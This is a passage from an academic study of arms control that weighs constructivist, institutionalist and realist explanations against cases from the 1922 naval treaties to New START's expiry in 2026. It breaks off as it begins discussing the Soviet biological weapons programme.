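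In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Distant seismic readings had led the Reagan administration to accuse Moscow of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set on underground tests. But seismic waves leave the Kazakh site more efficiently than the Nevada one, so a formula based on Nevada overstates the size of Soviet tests. For the experiment, technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast it did so indicated the size of the explosion. This gave both sides a check on their seismic estimates, and in 1990 they agreed on verification rules that allowed both methods.

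The experiment changed beliefs about rock and instruments, and an institutionalist can explain that as the effect of better information. A constructivist has to show that it also changed how the participants saw each other. Weapons scientists who had spent their careers on opposite sides worked for weeks at each other's most secret sites, and many remembered it as the moment they became colleagues. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, traces that cooperation to networks of scientists and strategists. But the two governments had signed the INF Treaty eight months before the first explosion, so the political thaw made the experiment possible. The participants' fond memories are also weak evidence of what their governments wanted.

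### From campaign to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a "life cycle" in which a norm emerges, spreads and becomes internalised. Different people drive each stage for different reasons.

| Stage | Who drives it | How it works | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners with an organisation behind them | Persuasion, often by giving an old practice a new name or meaning | Older norms block it, or the states that matter most refuse |
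| Cascade | Governments, international bodies, campaign networks | Praise, criticism and the wish to belong | Governments sign to relieve the pressure and change little |
| Internalisation | Professions and bureaucracies | Training, repetition and habit | The routine stops, or the people who believed in the rule leave |

The first stage often depends on a few determined people. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found the Red Cross and persuade commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Once enough states have adopted a norm, the rest may follow without any campaign at home. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, then reached about 48 more in the next twenty years. By the third stage, people no longer argue about the norm.

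Finnemore and Sikkink observe that norms rarely tip before about a third of states have adopted them, but they admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or can predict when they will. A tipping point, like a power shift, is therefore much easier to identify afterwards than to predict. The number of states may also be a poor guide in arms control. Some states are "critical" because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, and for limits on nuclear forces these are the few states that have the weapons. The norm life cycle describes worldwide prohibitions better than treaties between two rivals, which involve too few states to create pressure to conform.

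The best-known constructivist studies of weapons are accordingly about prohibitions. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asks why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even in wars against opponents that had none. Fear of retaliation only partly explains this restraint in Korea and Vietnam, and it explains even less in Iraq in 1991. Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed over these decades. At first, officials saw it as an obstacle. The minutes of a March 1953 National Security Council meeting record that President Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. Later officials increasingly treated non-use as part of what it meant to be a civilised country.

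The 1953 minutes are good evidence that the norm existed, because officials would have had no reason to plan to destroy an obstacle that wasn't there. They also show that leaders at the top of the American government had not yet internalised it. It is less certain what held Eisenhower back, because he also had to consider the reactions of allies, a possible Soviet response and a shortage of good targets in Korea.

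The prohibition on chemical weapons drew strength from its association with poison, which was already forbidden. Richard Price's work rejects the idea that some weapons become taboo because they are exceptionally cruel. Finnemore and Sikkink report that he considers chemical weapons no more terrible than many others that states use freely. Campaigners have to build connections like the one with poison, because the link between an old norm and a new one is seldom obvious.

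### Where norms stall or decay

A new norm always competes with older ones. When arms controllers ask a general staff for openness, the request conflicts with the officers' lifetime of training in secrecy. The officers can resist without being cynical, because they have internalised a different norm.

A norm can also stall after governments appear to have accepted it. Mantilla's *Deflective Cooperation* examines Cold War talks on conventional weapons in which governments faced social pressure to create an institution but continued to disagree over whether it was worth having. Some responded with weak compromises that saved face. High compliance with such a treaty, as with the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe, is weak evidence that members have accepted the norm.

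A norm can start to decay when the routine that supports it ends. Many of the American–Russian programmes that scientists helped create in the 1990s eventually faltered. One explanation is that scientists' influence depends on their access to leaders. Under the centralised Soviet system of the 1980s, a few well-placed scientists could help change policy on testing and missile defence once Gorbachev was willing to listen. After 1989, experts could speak much more freely but found it harder to get their ideas adopted. A norm carried by a small network is vulnerable if its members lose their patrons or retire before training successors.

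### Did China learn, or adapt?

China joined several arms control bodies in the 1980s and 1990s, after decades of treating them with suspicion. In *Social States*, a study of the years 1980 to 2000, Alastair Iain Johnston asks what changed and distinguishes three processes. Mimicking means copying what other members do, often because a newcomer does not know how else to behave. Social influence means conforming to win status or avoid embarrassment. Persuasion means coming to believe that the rule is right, and only persuasion amounts to internalisation.

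The 1996 test ban is the most useful case because signing it disadvantaged China. China had conducted 45 tests and the United States 1,050, so a ban preserved a large gap in experience. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, writes that it kept China's programme at a low technical level, especially in warhead reliability and the design of new warheads. A realist would expect a state in that position to refuse. Johnston argues that China signed mainly because of social influence. Its diplomats did not want to be seen blocking a treaty that most of the world supported, which would mean that China signed more because of how others would see it than because its own views had changed.

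*Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012), a review of Johnston's book, notes that Johnston relied largely on anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001, so readers cannot check them or tell what the same people thought later. Johnston acknowledges counterexamples, including China's refusal to join the landmine ban. Olson also objects that Johnston studies how others socialised China but ignores how the contact changed them.

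Later work gives little support to the idea that China was persuaded. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) finds that progress did not come from Chinese officials learning to think like Americans. Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a separate Chinese tradition. American and Soviet strategists saw arms control mainly as a way to reduce each side's fear of a surprise attack. China, the weaker party, saw the superpowers finish their own tests and then write rules to stop others from testing. It concluded that arms control was a tool for holding it back, and prioritized building up its forces and keeping them secret.

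Wu thinks China should now learn to see preventing nuclear war as a shared interest. Unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts since the mid-1980s have trained young Chinese scholars and let missile force officers listen to foreign debates, although the Pentagon stopped funding some of these meetings in 2019. But Wu also says Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept that this interest is shared until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. Wu thus concedes a good deal to realism, because on this account the balance of power has to change before the norm can take hold.

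### Does trust come before verification?

In *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, Alecsandru (2020) contrasts two views of how trust relates to verification. On the "inverse" view, which dominated American policy in the Cold War, states need more verification when they trust a rival less. Ola Dahlman, who led the Group of Scientific Experts for many years, likewise said that more trust means less need for verification. On the "trust first" view, states need some trust before they can agree on verification at all, because inspections make the host vulnerable.

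Alecsandru defends the second view, drawing on a 2016 study of the INF Treaty by Nicholas Wheeler and colleagues. In their account, Gorbachev accepted the treaty's risks partly because he had come to see Reagan as trustworthy. Alecsandru, whose doctoral work Wheeler supervised, finds this account too static because it follows only one leader's trust in another. In the thesis, Alecsandru treats trust as something two sides build together during negotiations, through what each does and how the other receives it, and applies the idea to SALT II, the Moscow Treaty and New START. Alecsandru also cites James Lebovic's finding that American hawks and doves both accepted ambiguities in the treaties they signed, and that how trustworthy they judged Moscow to be shaped what they would accept.

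Coe and Vaynman's minimum and maximum help reconcile the two views. If A trusts B more, A needs less monitoring, so the minimum falls. If B trusts A not to misuse what inspectors learn, B can tolerate more monitoring, so the maximum rises. Very low trust leaves no room for an agreement. Moderate trust makes a treaty possible, but only with a lot of inspection. With high trust, the parties may not bother with inspection. Intrusive inspection should therefore be most common between states that have begun to trust each other but are still unsure.

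The INF Treaty of 1987 and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 fit this pattern. The INF Treaty came early in a thaw and had extensive inspections, while the Moscow Treaty came when the Bush administration no longer considered Russia an enemy and had no verification of its own. But START's inspections were still running in 2002, so neither government was relying on trust alone. The INF inspections can also be explained without much trust in Reagan, for example by the scanner that protected the SS-25's secrets and by Gorbachev's wish to control his generals. Separating trust from these other causes would require records showing that a leader, because of a judgment about the other leader, accepted an inspection that advisers still thought dangerous.

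### Can inspection do harm?

A government that complies out of conviction may see verification as a sign of suspicion and resent it. Its officials may then come to regard the rule as an outside demand and do only what inspectors can check. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out.

The best evidence comes from studies of individuals. In a laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), one player decided how much to give a second player, who could set a minimum beforehand. Most first players gave less when the second set a minimum, and many said they took it as a sign of distrust. In a field study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw the extra time as a service they could buy, and it stayed high after the centres dropped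 the fine.

The behavior of late parents is weak evidence about how states respond to inspections of missile bases. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves warn that findings about individual self-esteem are difficult to apply to states. Treaty inspections are also usually reciprocal and agreed in advance, so they don't single out any one state. West German officials saw some benefit in nuclear inspections, and the INF inspections coincided with a rapid improvement in relations. Even Iraq's resistance is a doubtful example, because Saddam Hussein had reason to fear for his own safety.

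There is somewhat better evidence that public pressure to join talks can backfire. Wu reports that the first Trump administration tried to shame China into negotiations in 2020 and failed, and argues that coercion confirms the Chinese belief that arms control is a political weapon. But China had other reasons to refuse, including a much smaller arsenal. For now, crowding out is a reason to make inspections reciprocal and routine, but not a good reason to do without them, since a state with no commitment to the norm would then find it easier to cheat.

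### How would anyone know that a norm is internalised?

States comply because it benefits them, because they would be embarrassed to be caught breaking the rule, or because they think the rule is right, and these motives can look identical from outside. Checkel's *Why Comply?* contrasts incentives, which rationalists emphasise, with social learning, which constructivists emphasise, and tries to bridge the two.

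The repeated game from the institutionalist account helps to show what to look for. With a gain from cheating of 4, deterrence required a detection rate of about 22 percent. Suppose officials dislike breaking the rule so much that it costs them 2 even if nobody finds out. The gain is then worth only 2 to them, and a detection rate of 11 percent is enough. If the dislike is worth 4, they comply without any monitoring. But if the cost of 2 is embarrassment, which they suffer only when caught, the required rate falls only to 20 percent. (Many constructivists would object to treating a norm as a cost at all, because an official who has fully internalised a rule never considers breaking it.)

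A state that complies out of conviction would therefore be expected to keep complying after monitoring is lost, unlike one that complies out of calculation or fear of embarrassment. This is hard to test at the time because worse monitoring also means worse evidence of compliance, as with Trachtenberg's suspicion about Russian warheads. The test works best in retrospect, when a government opens its archives or its defectors talk.

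Another way to test whether officials have internalised a norm is to read their private records. If they have, they should not discuss breaking it, even when doing so would be useful. Officials also don't discuss options that would gain them nothing, so their silence is revealing only when the temptation was strong. Public excuses are weaker evidence. When the United States explained why it needed landmines in Korea, it acknowledged that a norm existed, but American officials may not have believed in it. For that reason, Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A justification in a secret memorandum is stronger evidence than one in a speech, because officials have no foreign audience to impress.

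Researchers can also test whether a profession or ministry has internalised a rule by looking at what happens when its people change. An internalised rule should outlast the leader who signed it, and new officials should follow it without fresh incentives. It should also affect decisions that the treaty does not cover. Checkel suggests that persuasion is most likely in private, less politicised settings, among people who face a new problem and have few fixed beliefs about it. The Group of Scientific Experts fits that description much better than a summit does.

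The American public has apparently not internalised the nuclear taboo, which is often treated as the strongest norm in the field. In survey experiments that Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2013, many Americans were willing to support a nuclear strike if it would work much better than a conventional one. Those who think the taboo is strong can reply that officials and military officers make the decision and may hold the norm more firmly. That is plausible but needs its own evidence.

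### A theory used as a plan

The most pointed political criticism of this school comes from Ford, who was an American assistant secretary of state when the paper appeared in 2020. Constructivists had observed that people make the international order and can therefore remake it. In Ford's account, Western leaders after the Cold War mistook this description for a "playbook" and assumed that rivals would change if the West set a good example and treated them warmly. Ford calls this "pseudo-constructivism".

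The examples are President Obama's 2009 promise to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and urge others to do the same, the policy of welcoming China into international institutions so it would become a "responsible stakeholder", and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. That agreement let Iran expand its uranium enrichment in later years, which Ford argues made sense only if Iran was going to be a different country by then. Instead, he writes, Russia and China expanded their forces, Iran became more aggressive, and Western confidence gave the authoritarian governments an extra reason to resist.

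Constructivists reply that nobody can remake a social relationship alone. Ford agrees, and says that real constructivists would have warned against the policy. Wendt had written that because international society has many centres of authority, attempts to steer it might have unintended consequences. Constructivism can also explain why engagement with the rivals disappointed. Ford describes how Moscow, Beijing and Tehran each built a national identity around opposition to the West. But if identities can harden as easily as they soften, a government cannot use the theory to predict which will happen.

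Ford's history is also open to dispute. Ford defends the policies of an administration in which Ford served, and infers what earlier officials believed from what they did, though they might have had other reasons. A government could support the Iran agreement to gain ten or fifteen years of close monitoring, without expecting Iran to change. Ford concedes that much of the Russian and Chinese challenge was likely anyway. Johnston (2021), in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China*, disputes the wider story, pointing out that it depends on claims about what engagement was designed to do and on a mostly unstated assumption about what would have happened without it.

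If the Iran agreement was a bet that Iran would change, the bet was never fully tested. The United States left the agreement in 2018, long before the main limits on enrichment were due to expire, so the outcome does not show whether longer contact would have changed Iran. Constructivists cannot say how long internalisation takes, so Ford's warning still applies to any government that lets a limit expire because it expects its rival to have changed by then.

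## Which agreements ended although compliance could be checked?

The United States left the Iran agreement while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits, so weak monitoring is a poor explanation for why the agreement ended. Four other regimes ended in similar circumstances. Their monitoring had gaps, especially in North Korea, but it could show whether the parties were complying with the main limits it covered.

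| Agreement | Main limits | Monitoring | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties | Battleships and battlecruisers: 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan; no ship over 35,000 tons | Notices of new ships and their size, checked by each navy's own intelligence | Japan gave notice in December 1934; the limits lapsed two years later |
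| ABM Treaty (1972) | Two defended sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and a consultative commission, no inspections | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| Non-proliferation treaty (NPT) and Agreed Framework (1994), North Korea | No nuclear weapons; a freeze on three reactors and a plutonium plant | International inspectors, seals and cameras | North Korea announced its exit in January 2003 |
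| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, to no more than 3.67 percent; a 300-kilogram stockpile | Daily access to enrichment plants; up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access elsewhere | The United States left in May 2018 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all | 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and notifications | Russia suspended it in February 2023; it expired on 5 February 2026 |

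### Japan and the naval ratio

The naval treaties required each government to tell the others when it began building a large warship and how big the ship would be. Attachés and spies could check these notices, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Foreign navies missed much of the excess tonnage in Japan's smaller ships, but Japan built no forbidden battleships while the treaties lasted.

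Japan did not accuse anyone of cheating when it gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Its diplomats wanted to replace the treaty's tonnage ratio with a single upper limit for all the major navies. They argued that a lower limit for Japan endangered its security and hurt its national pride. Britain and the United States refused, and in January 1936 Japan walked out of a new naval conference in London.

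The balance of power was changing, as a realist would expect. The United States had let its fleet fall below the treaty limits while Japan had built close to its own, so the gap between the two fleets was smaller than the ratio allowed. In March 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to fill the American quota, which meant Japan's position under the treaty was about to get worse.

Japan would be even worse off without a treaty, because American industry was several times the size of its own. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who accepted the ratio in Washington, had reasoned that an unlimited race would leave Japan further behind. In July 1940 Congress approved about 1.3 million tons of new warships in one law, more than four times the battleship tonnage that the 1922 treaty had allowed Japan.

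The more important change was in who controlled Japanese naval policy. In 1930 the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, overruled the naval staff to accept the London limits. Opponents accused him of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces, and a nationalist shot him that November. Naval officers took part in the murder of another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. Over the next two years the navy minister forced leading supporters of the treaties into retirement, which left few people who believed Katō's argument able to act on it.

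Constructivism helps to explain what the winning faction wanted. The faction's members saw the ratio as a mark of inferiority and gave little weight to how it restrained the Americans. But many officers had felt the same way in 1922 and 1930, when Japan signed. Their resentment led Japan to end the treaties only after they had gained control of the navy and Japan's seizure of Manchuria had made war with the United States more likely.

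### The radar that did not end the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty provided no inspectors, but American intelligence still found its most serious violation, the Krasnoyarsk radar, in the summer of 1983. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), one of the radar's buildings was to stand 270 feet tall, and Soviet officials had expected Washington to notice the radar soon after construction began. Several of them said that a legal site at Norilsk would have been very expensive because it required building on permafrost. They doubted that the United States would treat the Krasnoyarsk site as more than a technical violation.

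Detection was therefore almost certain, but it did not deter Moscow, which expected a weak response. Iklé had described this problem in 1961. Inspectors would not have helped much. Koch and colleagues point out that only satellites could have found the radar sooner, and that the two governments still disagreed about it after members of Congress visited the site in 1987.

For several years Soviet delegates said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, although it pointed towards the horizon. The Soviet government later offered to stop building it if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain, and then offered to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted on demolition. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to demolish it without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister publicly called the radar a clear violation.

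Koch and colleagues attribute the resolution of the radar dispute to sustained American pressure and Gorbachev's wish for better relations, and concede that Moscow might have held out longer under another leader. The pressure was also weaker than American statements suggested. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with existing agreements an essential prerequisite for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later with the dispute still unresolved. The consultative commission had made no progress on the radar, so presidents and foreign ministers had to settle the matter themselves. The ABM Treaty survived because the United States wanted the violation corrected more than it wanted to leave.

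By 2001 the United States wanted to leave the ABM Treaty, and compliance was no longer an issue. The last American compliance report to cover the treaty had found nothing in 1998 that raised questions. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. He said that the treaty hindered efforts to protect Americans from missiles fired by terrorists or "rogue" states, according to the transcript in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bush Announces U.S. Withdrawal From ABM Treaty*. The Arms Control Association reports that in its formal note, the United States cited countries and groups seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles.

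Realism explains why the United States risked little by leaving the ABM Treaty. Russia's economy was about 3 percent of the size of America's at market exchange rates, so Russia could not respond with an arms race. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which could penetrate missile defences. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) agreed that there was no threat. The Soviet Union had said that an American exit would justify leaving START. Russia nevertheless stayed in START and negotiated the Moscow Treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes, though it abandoned START II, which had never taken effect.

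However, the United States could have left the ABM Treaty with few consequences for a decade. President Clinton faced the same weakened Russia, and North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, but Clinton tried to amend the treaty and left the decision on deploying missile defences to the next president. Bush had campaigned on building them. Although the attacks of 11 September 2001 involved airliners rather than missiles, they made withdrawal easier for him to defend.

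Perkovich's *No Losers* adds that the withdrawal reflected a vision of a world in which defence dominates. A constructivist could build on that by pointing out that the American experts Adler studied had persuaded governments that mutual vulnerability was stabilising, but many Republicans never accepted the idea and some, including Reagan, found it immoral. The power shift gave opponents of the idea an opportunity, and the 2000 election put them in office.

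### North Korea and the limits of a verified freeze

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but admitted inspectors under a full safeguards agreement only in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it declared. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The crisis began because inspections had exposed a false declaration.

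North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and in October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. It froze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two power reactors, which had a target date of 2003. The reactors were of a type less suited to making bomb material. Inspectors stayed at the site and monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods, and for eight years they could confirm that the plutonium freeze was holding.

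Inspectors in North Korea could not see work outside the sites they monitored on enriching uranium, which is another route to a bomb. American intelligence found signs of this work, and US officials confronted North Korea in October 2002. The United States and its partners stopped oil shipments, and North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It blamed American threats and accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of serving American policy. It also said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons, but it tested one in October 2006.

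An institutionalist can fairly blame the agreement's end on the gap in inspection, which let North Korea start a second programme, to enrich uranium, while inspectors watched the first. But the United States did discover the enrichment effort. Its response led to the loss of a freeze that inspectors could verify, over a programme whose scale was uncertain. By 2007 American intelligence had only moderate confidence that the effort was continuing.

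Realism explains why North Korea wanted a deterrent better than it explains why the 1994 agreement collapsed when it did. North Korea had good reason to want one after losing Soviet support and falling far behind South Korea, but both had happened before the agreement. Koch and colleagues stress unequal stakes: Kim Jong Il thought the survival of his regime was in question, while the United States moved from threats to inducements after signing. Their explanation fits the 1990s better than 2002, when Washington was willing to let the agreement collapse.

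Politics in Washington helps explain that willingness. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the framework was signed, and many disliked paying for the oil. Work on the promised reactors fell so far behind that builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Bush's advisers distrusted the arrangement, and one of them, John Bolton, later wrote that the enrichment intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter it. Still, American politics did not make North Korea pursue enrichment, which began while the Clinton administration was defending the deal.

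The NPT continued for its other members after North Korea left. Egel and Vaynman observe that the exit did not start a rush for nuclear weapons, which helps explain why Choi could count the treaty as a regime that survived.

### Iran: an exit by the side that was not being inspected

The 2015 agreement was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants. They could also track uranium from the mine onwards and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed its own secret supply chain.

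The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded its 130-ton ceiling on heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected this each time. The Trump administration also told Congress twice in 2017 that Iran was complying. In April 2018 Israel revealed documents it had taken from an Iranian archive. The documents showed that Iran had lied about earlier weapons work, but not that it had exceeded the 2015 limits.

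President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire, that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. The last objection is an institutionalist one, but access to every site in Iran was only one of twelve demands that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed two weeks later. The others included an end to all enrichment and a withdrawal of Iranian forces from Syria, so better inspections alone would not have satisfied the administration.

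A power shift does not explain the decision well either, because the balance between the two countries had barely moved in three years. But the government in Washington had changed. Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and in March 2015, before the parties had finished negotiating, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Hillary Clinton, who lost the 2016 election, had supported the deal. Perkovich attributes the exit to Trump's loathing of Obama and to a delusion that he could force a better bargain. Personal motives are hard to establish, but the senators' letter shows that the risk of a US exit did not depend on Trump's feelings.

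The repeated game explains Iran's reaction better than it explains the American exit. Renewed sanctions removed most of what Iran gained by complying, and a European scheme to keep trade going completed only one transaction. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year and then exceeded them in steps. It reduced the inspectors' access in February 2021, reached 60 percent enrichment that April, and removed more of the inspectors' cameras in 2022.

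In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

The Iran deal's "snapback" clause let a party restore United Nations sanctions without leaving the agreement. Egel and Vaynman had praised it as a flexible way to punish violations. The United States tried to use the clause in 2020, but most Security Council members said it could not because it had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The sanctions were meant to bring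 Iran back into compliance, but they did little once Iran had lost the rewards for complying.

### New START: a treaty that outlived its inspections

New START's warhead limit was the hardest to verify, because satellite images can show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host country therefore declared the number of warheads on every missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted the covered objects on its front end. According to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, each country carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed in 2011, and up to ten of them could include such a count.

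Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it could expose large-scale cheating. If a tenth of the missiles carried more warheads than declared, inspectors choosing at random would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one in a year. If only one missile in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10 percent.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, called off a meeting of the treaty's commission that November and suspended the treaty in February 2023. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) describes Russia's complaints, which include how the United States had converted 56 missile launchers and 41 bombers and how sanctions affected inspectors' travel. Russia also wanted future talks to take account of British and French weapons. But its main grievance was that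 the West was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine.

Russia complained, among other things, that Ukraine, with American help, had tried to strike the bases that Americans now wanted to inspect. This complaint closely fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but the danger to the bases does not explain why Russia also stopped sending routine data and refused to meet in the commission. Heather Williams, an analyst whom Bugos quotes, thought Russia was probably trying to use the treaty as leverage to end American support for Ukraine. Keohane and Martin had praised linking issues as a way to strengthen cooperation, but here a dispute over a war spread to a treaty that had been working.

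Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits, and satellites could still give useful evidence. The Deep Cuts Commission judged that each side could probably monitor the limits of 700 and 800 with confidence, but would find the limit of 1,550 warheads harder to monitor. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department had high confidence, even without inspections, that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, but did not find that this threatened American security.

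New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep its central limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave the official reasons in a speech reproduced in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He said that China was on track to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030, and that the treaty left out Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons and new systems such as a nuclear-powered torpedo. He credited the inspections with "some level of verification" and did not present their loss as the main problem.

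Of the five cases, this one supports realism most strongly because it fits Trachtenberg's point about a second major nuclear rival. But China's nuclear buildup does not fully explain why Washington let a one-year offer lapse while it looked for a better deal. Liang notes that in January 2026 Trump said he would make a deal with Russia without China.

Judging by their statements, neither Russia nor the United States has so far begun an open arms race since New START expired. Russia's foreign minister said on 11 February that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Six days later an American official denied that there was any "gentlemen's agreement" to do so, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if each country fully loaded all its missiles and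 bombers, though it describes this as highly unlikely.

### Domestic politics as a rival cause

None of the three schools puts domestic politics first. Constructivists come closest, but they focus mainly on the ideas a country's people hold, and an arms control regime can end without anyone changing their mind if an election or a purge brings different people to power. Perkovich puts this kind of change at the centre. Leaders will not make a bargain abroad if the compromise does them more political harm than good at home, and party polarisation in the United States has made compromise more politically damaging. He thinks almost all Republican senators would now reject any treaty that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would accept.

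Comparing successive governments of the same country that faced nearly the same balance of power can separate the effects of domestic politics from those of power. The clearest comparison involves New START, a treaty that survived. In late 2020 the Trump administration offered only a short extension, on condition that Russia accept a warhead freeze and new verification measures, and Russia refused. President Biden agreed to a full five-year extension within two weeks of taking office, although arsenals had changed little in the meantime.

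The Iran deal is a fairly clear case, since a change of president explains the American withdrawal better than a shift in power does. Domestic change also explains Japan's decision to leave the naval treaties better than relative strength does, but the conquest of Manchuria had altered Japan's situation between 1930 and 1934. The end of the ABM Treaty is harder to attribute to domestic change because the September 11 attacks came shortly before the United States announced its withdrawal. American politics explains part of the collapse of the Agreed Framework with North Korea, but little about why Pyongyang was enriching uranium. China's rise played a larger part in the expiry of New START, and domestic politics may matter most in explaining why no successor was ready.

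Realists could reasonably reply that power determines which governments are able to act on their domestic politics. Perkovich reports a common view abroad that American economic and military power lets the United States leave agreements without severe consequences. A weak state whose voters elected an equally hostile leader might have had to stay. The realist argument is probably right for the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal, but the United States has been powerful for decades, so its power cannot explain why a regime ended in a particular year.

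Evidence about domestic politics is also uneven across countries. American officials write memoirs and testify to Congress, while outsiders know little about arguments inside the North Korean or Russian leadership. Domestic politics may seem to matter more in American exits partly because those exits are better documented.

In three of these cases, the order of events suggests that weak monitoring was not the original cause of failure. North Korea expelled its inspectors after oil deliveries had stopped, Iran restricted them after the United States had left the deal, and Russia refused them after its invasion of Ukraine had badly damaged relations with Washington. Someone who looked only at the final months would find poor monitoring in all three cases and might mistake it for the cause.

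These five cases were included because they ended, so they cannot show how dangerous power shifts are to a regime. Koch and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own four cases, all of which involve violations. Suppose that a power shift came before three of the five endings. If only four regimes had ever gone through such a shift, three out of four would have ended, and a government would be right to expect that a regime would probably end after one, but if thirty had, only one in ten would have ended.

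To estimate the real rate, a researcher would need to list every agreement in force on a given date and follow them all, whether or not their members' relative power changed. Such a list could include START, which took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and ran for its full fifteen years while Russia's economy collapsed and recovered. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) is otherwise severe about Moscow's record, but it describes strategic nuclear arms as the area in which Russia had consistently complied.

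## Which agreements failed through hidden cheating or a weak norm?

During most of the years when Russia kept New START's limits, inspectors were counting warheads at its missile bases. In the same years Russia was testing and deploying a missile that another treaty banned, and no inspector had the right to look for it. The Soviet Union had earlier built an enormous biological weapons programme under a treaty with no inspectors. Institutionalists would expect this pattern, because they think states cheat where they can hide it. But governments also resist monitoring most where they have most to hide, so weak monitoring may not be what causes the cheating.

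### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and that November the United States gave up its offensive programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

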